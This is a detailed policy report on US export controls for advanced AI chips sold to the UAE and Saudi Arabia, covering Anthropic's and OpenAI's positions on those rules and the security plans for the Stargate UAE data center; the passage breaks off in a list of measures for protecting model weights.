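# Anthropic and OpenAI on Gulf AI data centers, Gulf money and chip export conditions

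## US export rules for AI chips in the Gulf, 2025 to 2026

The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and GB300, which companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Where they apply, the seller needs an export license from BIS for a given shipment or recipient, and BIS can attach conditions to it. The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, want very large numbers of these chips for domestic data centers. The American AI developers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have joined the public debate over the terms of these sales. In early 2025 that debate was mostly about a rule that BIS never enforced.

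### What a license condition can guard against

Chips matter to export policy because they supply compute, the computing power needed to train a model, and because they are physical goods that inspectors can count. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that more capable models would help hostile actors develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without having paid for the training. Location matters because it determines whose law applies to the chips and who controls physical access to them. A government that hosts a large cluster could inspect it or, in a crisis, seize it, and US regulators could do little about that once the chips had arrived.

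A data center in Abu Dhabi raises three security concerns, and an export condition that addresses one may not address the others. The first is diversion, in which controlled chips pass to a buyer or country not allowed to have them, usually by smuggling. Vetting buyers and counting chips after delivery both help against it. The second is remote access, in which a Chinese company, for example, rents the machines over a network. Counting chips would not detect this because they never leave the data center, so the useful check is on the data center's customers. The third is theft of model weights, in which an intruder or a bribed employee copies a file. Preventing this requires weight protection, which means technical, physical and personnel measures that stop the copying.

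### The Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, and about 120 countries under caps. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none of these chips. The Gulf states were in the capped middle tier.

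The Gulf already faced a license requirement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required one for destinations in its Country Group D:4, a list concerned with missile technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the UAE was on that list. The framework described in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) added caps, under which officials would presume approval until a country's total reached a set allocation and refuse licenses after that.

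Large data center operators could avoid the country cap by winning approved status. An American or allied company with "universal" approval could build almost anywhere without further licenses, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country, such as the United Arab Emirates. A US company also had to keep half of its controlled chips in the United States. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, and these limits were one way it would do so.

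Small buyers could receive up to about 1,700 H100s per calendar year without a license. The regulation's text, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), sets the limit at 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores roughly 15,800. The limit applied to each recipient, regardless of the number of shipments or exporters, and BIS counted subsidiaries' chips toward their ultimate parent company's limit. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, gives the same limit and adds that sales through distributors did not qualify. Unrelated shell companies would each have had their own quota. To guard against this, BIS required a signed certification from each recipient and advance notice of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s.

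The rule would also have introduced the first US export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) points out. The controls would have covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best of those. It also let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send their weights abroad without a license, except to arms-embargoed countries. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore have run their models in the Gulf without a license, but BIS said it would impose security conditions on how the most advanced models were stored abroad.

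### The rescission and the first large authorizations

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials to disregard the rule, though its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS went back to enforcing the chip controls from before January 2025. The rule's caps no longer applied to the Gulf, but exports of controlled chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still required a license.

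Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule also created doubt about a 2023 rule that required a license for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters began asking whether it still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did. Quartz (2026) reported that by then it was an open question whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses.

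Also in May 2025, the United States and the UAE concluded a framework for cooperation on AI. It is a government-to-government agreement, in which a state accepts duties, such as export checks, in return for more chips. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register in July 2026, BIS described the framework as a deal to ensure robust cooperation in critical technologies. BIS also said the UAE was committed to effective export controls but listed no specific duties, so the UAE's obligations are hard to establish from the US public account.

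The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the first large authorizations on November 19, 2025. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That limit is about twenty times the number of chips allowed under the old small-buyer exception, and the GB300 is a much more powerful chip. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the two companies about those requirements and would monitor compliance.

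Conditions existed, but outsiders could not tell which of the three risks they addressed. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called on the Commerce Department to publish the conditions. The institute supported the sales, arguing that the side with the most compute will lead in AI and that the United States can out-build China only with overseas partners, especially in the Gulf.

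### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS dropped individual licensing for the most important buyers in the UAE. It moved the country from the D:4 list to A:5, a list of favored destinations. That step alone would have exempted every buyer in the UAE from the chip license requirement, because BIS was enforcing it only for certain D-group countries that were not also on A:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted recipients listed in a new annex, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations. The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on that list.

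| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under License Exception STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Eligible | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No license | Not eligible | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Eligible | No expiry date |
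| MGX | License, with favorable review | Not eligible | |
| All others, Anthropic among them | License, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not eligible | |

License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization) lets approved recipients receive certain military, satellite and dual-use goods without individual licenses. BIS expects the American companies to use it for items such as thermal cameras to guard data centers.

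BIS chose eight American companies for the list, including OpenAI and Oracle but not Anthropic, and gave no reason for its choice. A company's absence from the list is not a refusal. Anyone left out can request an advisory opinion, which the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single license can cover many chips, and one approval in November 2025 covered 35,000.

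G42 and Core42 have less secure approvals than the American companies. In the preamble, BIS wrote that if the two fail to become US companies by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply like anyone else to keep their status. Under the annex, which has no such test, their approval lapses on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Covington read the two passages together to mean that the companies can avoid the expiry by becoming American. That is probably what BIS meant, but the notice does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether moving a headquarters, selling a majority stake or setting up a Delaware parent would be enough. The deadline could affect Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi data center project that G42 is building and OpenAI has joined.

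In one sentence of the preamble, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm that has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The sentence is a statement of policy, and MGX still needs a license.

Supplement no. 8 has no rules on data center security and does not require anyone using license-free chips to protect model weights. BIS can write conditions into a license, as it did in November 2025, but it cannot attach them to a shipment that needs no license. Unless G42 has made the same promises elsewhere, for instance under the US-UAE framework, the November 2025 conditions apply only to the chips it bought under license. Part 744 of the regulations, which covers prohibited uses and users, still applies to license-free chips. Chinese-headquartered companies in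 the UAE still need a license, whoever sells to them.

Commerce defended the rule mainly on the grounds that the UAE is an ally. It cited decades of joint work against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies that operation as the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Commerce also noted that the UAE runs its own trade controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country who works with the local authorities. This is the only part of the case that bears on diversion, and no part of it concerns model weights.

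CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt. She pointed to MGX's use of a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, a crypto company affiliated with the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty, and demanded that Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced it, though a regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence. Warren also objected that G42 was getting license-free chips despite reported concerns about diversion to China. This objection is easier to judge from the rule's text, and it has some force because BIS gave up its review of each sale to the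 largest Emirati buyer and published no new safeguard in its place.

### Remote access and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could for the most part legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a model trained for a Chinese company would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial rental remained legal.

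The interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of that opening. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). Exporters now need a license for chips they know will go to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, at one data center or across several linked ones. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would presumably stay under the threshold, but chips spread out that way are poorly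 suited to training one large model.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data center that later takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold needs a license at that point. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave operators who already had such customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, like those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt.

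G42's place on the July list does not exempt it from the new control. BIS put that control in part 744, and had said in July that listing does not override part 744. G42 can therefore import chips without a license and still need one to rent enough of them to a Chinese company. The November rule also adds a license requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, none of them in the Gulf: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

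In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights. The United States again has no export control written specifically for weights, as was the case before January 2025. To protect its weights, a developer that runs its best model in a Gulf data center has to rely on its own measures, those of its host, and any unpublished terms the US government has agreed to.

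## What the two companies asked of US chip rules in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI took positions on the Diffusion Rule in spring 2025, before the Trump administration dropped it. On March 13, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs sent the White House science office proposals for a national AI plan, including a chapter on export controls (Lehane, 2025). Anthropic submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to BIS on April 29.

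Both companies wanted to keep the three tiers of countries and to keep advanced chips out of China. They differed over the capped middle tier, which included the Gulf states. Anthropic wanted to keep the caps and let countries qualify for more chips by accepting obligations. OpenAI wanted to move many middle-tier countries into the top tier, where no caps would apply.

### Anthropic's case for keeping the rule

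Anthropic argued that compute determines who leads in AI. It relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Chips have doubled in power about every two years, so a country that can buy only chips below a fixed performance limit falls further behind each year. Anthropic estimated that by 2027 such a country could pay ten times as much to train a model. At one doubling every two years, a tenfold gap takes about six and a half years to develop, so the estimate fits a country limited to chips from around 2020, when Nvidia launched the A100.

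As evidence, Anthropic quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint and said Chinese labs might need up to four times the compute to match American results. It also cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese labs only threefold. Over three years that difference compounds to a factor of about 4.6. But the Chinese slowdown began before the controls that Anthropic credits for it, since Washington did not restrict chips like the A100 until the second half of 2022, and this makes the Epoch AI figures weaker evidence than Liang's remark.

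Anthropic also worried that without strong controls, American companies would probably move AI infrastructure offshore, because some countries were offering hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to attract it. Within three to five years, Anthropic wrote, the United States might depend on foreign data centers to run its models and perhaps to train them. It compared this to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, where Chinese firms now have more than 90% of the global solar industry and 80% of battery production capacity.

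The comparison with solar panels is loose because solar manufacturing went to Chinese competitors, whereas a data center in the Gulf can run American chips for an American customer. Anthropic's stronger argument was that chips and grid equipment were too scarce to build at scale both at home and abroad in the near term, so a large cluster overseas would displace one in the United States.

The comment did not single out the Gulf, but in an earlier filing to the White House science office, on March 6, Anthropic (2025) warned that some authoritarian regimes were "actively courting American AI companies" with cheap energy, and cited two articles on data centers in the Middle East in a footnote. Companies that trained models or stored weights in such countries would risk theft, and foreign governments could disrupt their operations or coerce them. These risks come from where the data centers are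 located and would remain even if no chips reached China.

The smuggling cases in Anthropic's April comment vary in relevance. In one directly relevant case, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Anthropic also cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. Those chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each. That is roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they cannot have been top-end AI processors.

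Anthropic's most colorful examples of chip smuggling were processors hidden in a prosthetic baby bump and chips packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Both examples came from press reports, but the baby bump story was about a woman carrying some 200 Intel desktop processors, which have little to do with AI training.

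Finally, Anthropic asked BIS not to pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the May 15 compliance date. Its figures came from an earlier control on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Those orders show that Chinese buyers rush to beat a deadline, but they were legal, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for purchases through third countries. BIS stopped enforcing the rule two weeks after Anthropic's request.

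### Anthropic's requests

The request that mattered most for the Gulf was for government-to-government agreements. Before a country at high risk of chip smuggling could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, it would have to:

- align its export controls with those of the United States;
- take security measures against smuggling and against remote access by China;
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

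Anthropic had made the same request in March without mentioning remote access, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026. Anthropic also suggested letting middle-tier countries with strong data center security move up a tier.

The figure of 50,000 matches the rule's cap. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts each country's allocation at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and notes that an agreement with Washington could double it. Anthropic did not specify whether its figure applied to a country or to a single data center, and it set no upper limit for a country that signed an agreement. It also counted chips, while BIS counted processing power, so Anthropic's limit would loosen as chips improve. The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in November 2025 would have fallen below Anthropic's threshold,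 although they probably supply more compute than 50,000 H100s.

Anthropic also asked BIS to lower the 1,700-H100 limit under which small buyers needed no license. It valued an order of that size at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 per chip. In its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company warned that people could "make multiple purchases just under this limit" to avoid scrutiny. If the limit had applied to each order, 30 orders of 1,699 chips, for about $1.2 billion in total, would have brought in about 51,000 chips without a license review, slightly more than a middle-tier country's entire allocation.

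The limit applied to each recipient's total for the year rather than to each order, so a single buyer would have used up its quota with the first order. The Bureau of Industry and Security text also required recipients to report when they reached the limit. A smuggler would have needed 30 unrelated shell companies, and halving the limit would have doubled that number to 60. Anthropic's comment describes Chinese firms setting up shell companies at a rapid pace, so the loophole was real, though narrower than the summary suggested. Anthropic proposed no new figure and left the choice to an interagency committee.

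In its other two requests, Anthropic briefly asked for more money for BIS enforcement, without naming a sum, and for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without specifying which ones. The Diffusion Rule already contained a control on weights.

### OpenAI's redrawn tiers

OpenAI treated export policy partly as a matter of market share. Lehane wrote that the United States should be "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible should build on American AI. He proposed keeping the rule's three tiers but changing the criteria for membership.

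Tier I would include allies and any other country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a relatively low risk of diversion. Tier II would include only countries with a history of failing to stop diversion to Tier III, and they could work their way up to Tier I. China and a few countries aligned with it would make up Tier III and remain under strict controls, which Lehane suggested might extend to more chips and to chipmaking components.

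OpenAI wanted no country caps on compute in Tier I. The rule already exempted the 18 allies in its top tier from caps, so this would have helped only the countries that OpenAI wanted to move up to Tier I. For Tier II, Lehane proposed additional measures on top of "the steps above", which could be read to include removing caps. He gave no figure for how many chips a Tier II country could have.

OpenAI proposed security requirements for data centers instead of caps. Lehane listed measures the requirements "could include" and left officials to choose among them. Operators could have no relationships with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries and could not use Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips. Companies headquartered in Tier I countries would have to keep corporate control. Operators would also need cybersecurity, model weight security and personnel security, and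 would have to keep them up to date. A buyer in a Tier II country could get advanced chips by meeting these requirements and adding further governance controls and technical protections against diversion, such as hardware mechanisms.

OpenAI was much less enthusiastic about export controls on the weights themselves. It said controls on "model weights—if any—" should balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models. This is compatible with its call for weight security, since a company can want guards and encryption at its overseas data centers and still not want to apply for a license to send its models there.

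### Where the UAE would fall

Neither company named the UAE. Under Anthropic's proposal, the UAE would have started in the middle tier, where the rule had put it. It would have needed an agreement to host more than 50,000 chips if Washington considered it a high smuggling risk, which was likely given reported concerns about diversion through G42. BIS has not published the UAE's specific obligations under the May 2025 US-UAE framework, so outsiders cannot check whether the framework would have met Anthropic's three duties.

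Under OpenAI's tests, a country with no record of diversion and no commitment to democratic AI principles fits none of the three tiers. The UAE is a monarchy, but Lehane defined the commitment as deploying AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", which a government can promise without holding competitive elections. American officials could plausibly have put the UAE in Tier I or Tier II, depending on how they read that promise and how seriously they took the reports about G42.

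The choice of tier would have determined whether G42, an Emirati company, could own and control a data center full of American chips. Tier I would have allowed this, but buyers in Tier II would have had to meet the Tier I security requirements, including control by a company headquartered in a Tier I country. BIS adopted a similar idea in July 2026, when it made G42's license-free status conditional on its becoming a US company.

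### How specific each proposal was

| Issue | Anthropic, April 2025 | OpenAI, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Agreement required above 50,000 chips in high-risk countries; license-free limit below 1,700 H100s | No country caps in Tier I; no figure for Tier II |
| Diversion | Duties for host governments; more money for BIS | Stricter terms for countries with a record of diversion; protections built into hardware |
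| Remote access | Host government must act against Chinese access | No use of data centers for Tier III military or intelligence missions |
| Location | Keep the rule's domestic compute requirements and foreign caps | Control by companies headquartered in Tier I |
| Weight protection | "Robust" data center security for countries that want to move up a tier | Weight, cyber and personnel security at data centers |
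| Export controls on weights | Yes, for "certain" weights | "If any" |

Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about quantity and location. OpenAI wanted to attract data centers to the United States with tax credits, faster permits and new transmission lines, but it did not ask for a limit on building them abroad.

The two companies differed less on smuggling. Anthropic cited smuggling cases and said what host governments should do. OpenAI proposed a technical safeguard that was not in Anthropic's comment, and proposed using a country's record on diversion as the test for Tier II.

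OpenAI's proposal was slightly more specific than Anthropic's about weight security as a condition for overseas data centers. It covered the condition in a single line and gave no standard that an inspector could apply. OpenAI published a separate paper on security in May. Anthropic's March filing was more detailed. It asked for federal security standards for training and inference clusters and for technology that keeps weights encrypted even while a model is running, but it proposed these measures to secure American labs, not as conditions for exporting chips. Neither company gave BIS a weight protection standard that it could have written into a license for a data center in Abu Dhabi.

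### The objection to caps

Critics of the Diffusion Rule thought the caps would hurt the United States more than China. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) accepted controls aimed at China and Russia but called the wider framework "overdesigned, yet underinformed". Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that demand for American chips would fall and that other countries would build computing systems without them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress that the rule would force his company to retreat from most of the world and that Huawei was already stepping in. Nolan reported that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators" to win in AI.

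In its comment, Anthropic responded to the point about Huawei by calculating that the company's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, delivered half the computing performance per watt of Nvidia's GB200. Only about 20% of Ascend 910B chips came off the production line free of defects. With those problems, Huawei would struggle to supply enough chips to fill a Gulf data center, whatever the Gulf states wanted. Anthropic also expected demand for advanced chips to exceed supply for years, in which case Nvidia could sell in the US whatever it could not sell abroad.

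This answer is good for the next few years but weaker after that. If Chinese production improves, countries that have been under a cap will have had a reason to prepare to switch to Chinese chips. The scarcity argument also helps explain Nvidia's suspicion, since fewer chips for the Gulf would mean more for American developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and OpenAI had its own commercial interest in wider access.

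### Both positions up to late 2026

After the rule ended, Anthropic concentrated on China. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the administration's plan but called strict export controls a crucial next step. In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Clark objected to the administration's decision to license H20 sales to China after all (*Questions for the Record*, Clark 2025). He also told Congress that smuggling through third countries remained an urgent problem, and he endorsed a $303 million budget for BIS, a figure the April comment had not given.

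Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition with China, repeated much of the company's 2025 argument. It said Washington should close the loopholes for smuggled chips and foreign data centers and spend more on enforcement, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. In a change from 2025, it also urged the administration to promote American AI hardware and models abroad, because "trusted American infrastructure" would deny China a foothold. OpenAI had made a similar argument in March 2025. Anthropic's recommendation included no cap or list of countries, and the paper did not repeat the company's request for an agreement above 50,000 chips.

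Anthropic's view of Huawei had also developed. The paper cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but warned that Chinese data centers could spread through poorer countries by 2028. It explained that China could export its own chips if it met domestic demand with American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented. By that reasoning, stopping leaks of American chips to China does more to hold back Huawei abroad than selling freely to third countries would.

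*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The charge is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's paper. In it, Anthropic addressed the objection that scarcity would push Chinese labs to innovate, and answered that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

Anthropic called again for tighter controls in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). In September it quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Nvidia. The group had asked Congress to remove three bills from the annual defense legislation, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026), and Anthropic supported all three. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their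 AI chips, which could help detect diversion from the Gulf. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review chip licenses for adversaries, and the MATCH Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

OpenAI's position became less clear. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported strict controls on China, but a framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line on strengthening export controls and did not name China. By October, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that the company had stopped pushing for limits, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*. One lobbyist attributed the silence to reluctance to challenge President Trump. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI that February, though nothing in the report shows that the money changed OpenAI's policy.

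Some OpenAI staff were unsure where the company stood. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, shared a news story about the shift on the company's Slack and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*. Within weeks, OpenAI again publicly supported export controls. Citing Bloomberg, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported on November 13 that the company supported an initiative in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips.

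## Stargate UAE and OpenAI's promises on security

On May 7, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a program to help foreign governments with data centers of their own. Eight weeks earlier, it had asked the White House for wider chip exports under security requirements. The program was part of Stargate, the American data center venture OpenAI had started in January with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI wanted ten partner countries or regions in the first phase, and the UAE became the first about two weeks after the announcement.

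### What a partner country gets and pays for

OpenAI offers a partner country help with building data centers there and a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, for uses such as health care and education. OpenAI and the country also both put money into a national start-up fund. In return, the country invests in expanding Stargate. OpenAI published no prices and did not say who would pay for the local data center.

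OpenAI presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: people can choose how they work with AI, governments do not use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. OpenAI also said that respecting democratic processes and human rights was critical, but as in its March proposal, it set no test for how a partner government comes to power. It also did not explain how it would check a partner's promises.

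### The Abu Dhabi cluster

Six companies announced Stargate UAE on May 22, 2025, a week after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. It is a one-gigawatt cluster on a campus planned for five gigawatts, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. According to the launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides the network and its security. SoftBank is a partner with no stated task. Most of the security questions about the project arise because an Emirati company builds the data center where an American company runs its models.

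OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also describes an Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, but gives no amount. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* reported that the UAE would invest dollar for dollar. Reuters has put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, so a full match would equal about 2% of the $1.4 trillion the UAE had already pledged to invest in the United States. Abu Dhabi already had a stake in the American venture through MGX.

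OpenAI added that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not explain how this differed from ordinary access. It also said the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has since talked about AI services as an Emirati export. Its operators will have a greater need to know who is renting the chips as the cluster gains foreign customers.

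### Progress and the Iran war

Construction has run later than Abu Dhabi hoped. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 workers were on site in December 2025, when the Emirati official Khaldoon Al Mubarak said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The first batch of advanced chips had arrived by May 2026, according to an Emirati statement cited in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

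The third quarter passed, and in late October G42 still expected to start up the first phase in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. On November 17, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the phase as "supposed to be live this year". Apparently, none of Stargate UAE was running by mid-November.

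The war that began in February 2026 has changed plans for the later phases more than plans for the first. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

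Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus as a result, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE will probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes interceptors against drones and missiles. The first phase will stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, with the details under continuous review. OpenAI reported "good progress".

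State-backed companies kept building during the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The physical risk is still much higher than it looked in May 2025, and an export license can't protect a data center from missiles. Spreading the computing across more sites would limit the damage from a single strike, but it would also give inspectors more sites to visit and OpenAI more buildings to guard.

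### How many chips 200 megawatts can run

The partners have not said how many chips they will install. The New Arab published an estimate based on figures from the analyst firm TrendForce, which reckons a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers, or roughly 100,000 chips.

TrendForce's figure covers only the server. If the 200 megawatts also has to power cooling and other equipment, and these add a fifth to the servers' consumption, the number of chips drops to about 86,000. Either way, the first phase alone would hold around twice Anthropic's 50,000-chip threshold for a government-to-government agreement. The full gigawatt could power close to 500,000 chips.

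The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in November 2025 would draw about 68 megawatts, a third of the first phase's capacity. The chips for the rest of that phase would have to come from later approvals or from American partners' own imports, though G42 has not needed a license since July 2026. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described a draft deal for 500,000 chips a year through 2027, with a fifth for G42 and the remainder for American companies. One year's quota would be about enough to fill all of Stargate UAE.

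### OpenAI's three security commitments

OpenAI published a short paper on security for the program on May 17, 2025, five days before the launch in Abu Dhabi. In it, OpenAI made three commitments, all mainly about protecting its models. On diversion and remote access, OpenAI offered only to work with the US agencies that oversee export controls.

**Layered model security.** OpenAI promised to protect its models with a combination of information security, governance and physical security, and to strengthen that protection as the models become more capable. It mentioned hardware-backed security, cryptography and "zero-trust architecture", in which the system checks every access request, even one from inside the network. It also promised to keep investing in defenses against insider threats and supply chain attacks.

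The paper has little technical detail, but it links to an earlier OpenAI post with more, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). The post's most important idea for a data center in another company's building is to keep model weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip. Each chip would have its own cryptographic identity, and OpenAI could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. A technician who copied a storage drive in Abu Dhabi would then be unable to read the weights without an approved chip. OpenAI cautioned that this technology was still young and its success "far from given".

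The post also proposed isolating the most sensitive systems from the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not suit internet-facing tools, and Stargate UAE is largely for such tools, since the partners advertise it for quick responses to users. Other measures would suit the site better:

- strict separation between customers, so that a break-in at one cannot expose another's weights;
- a rule that unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians cannot reach the weights;
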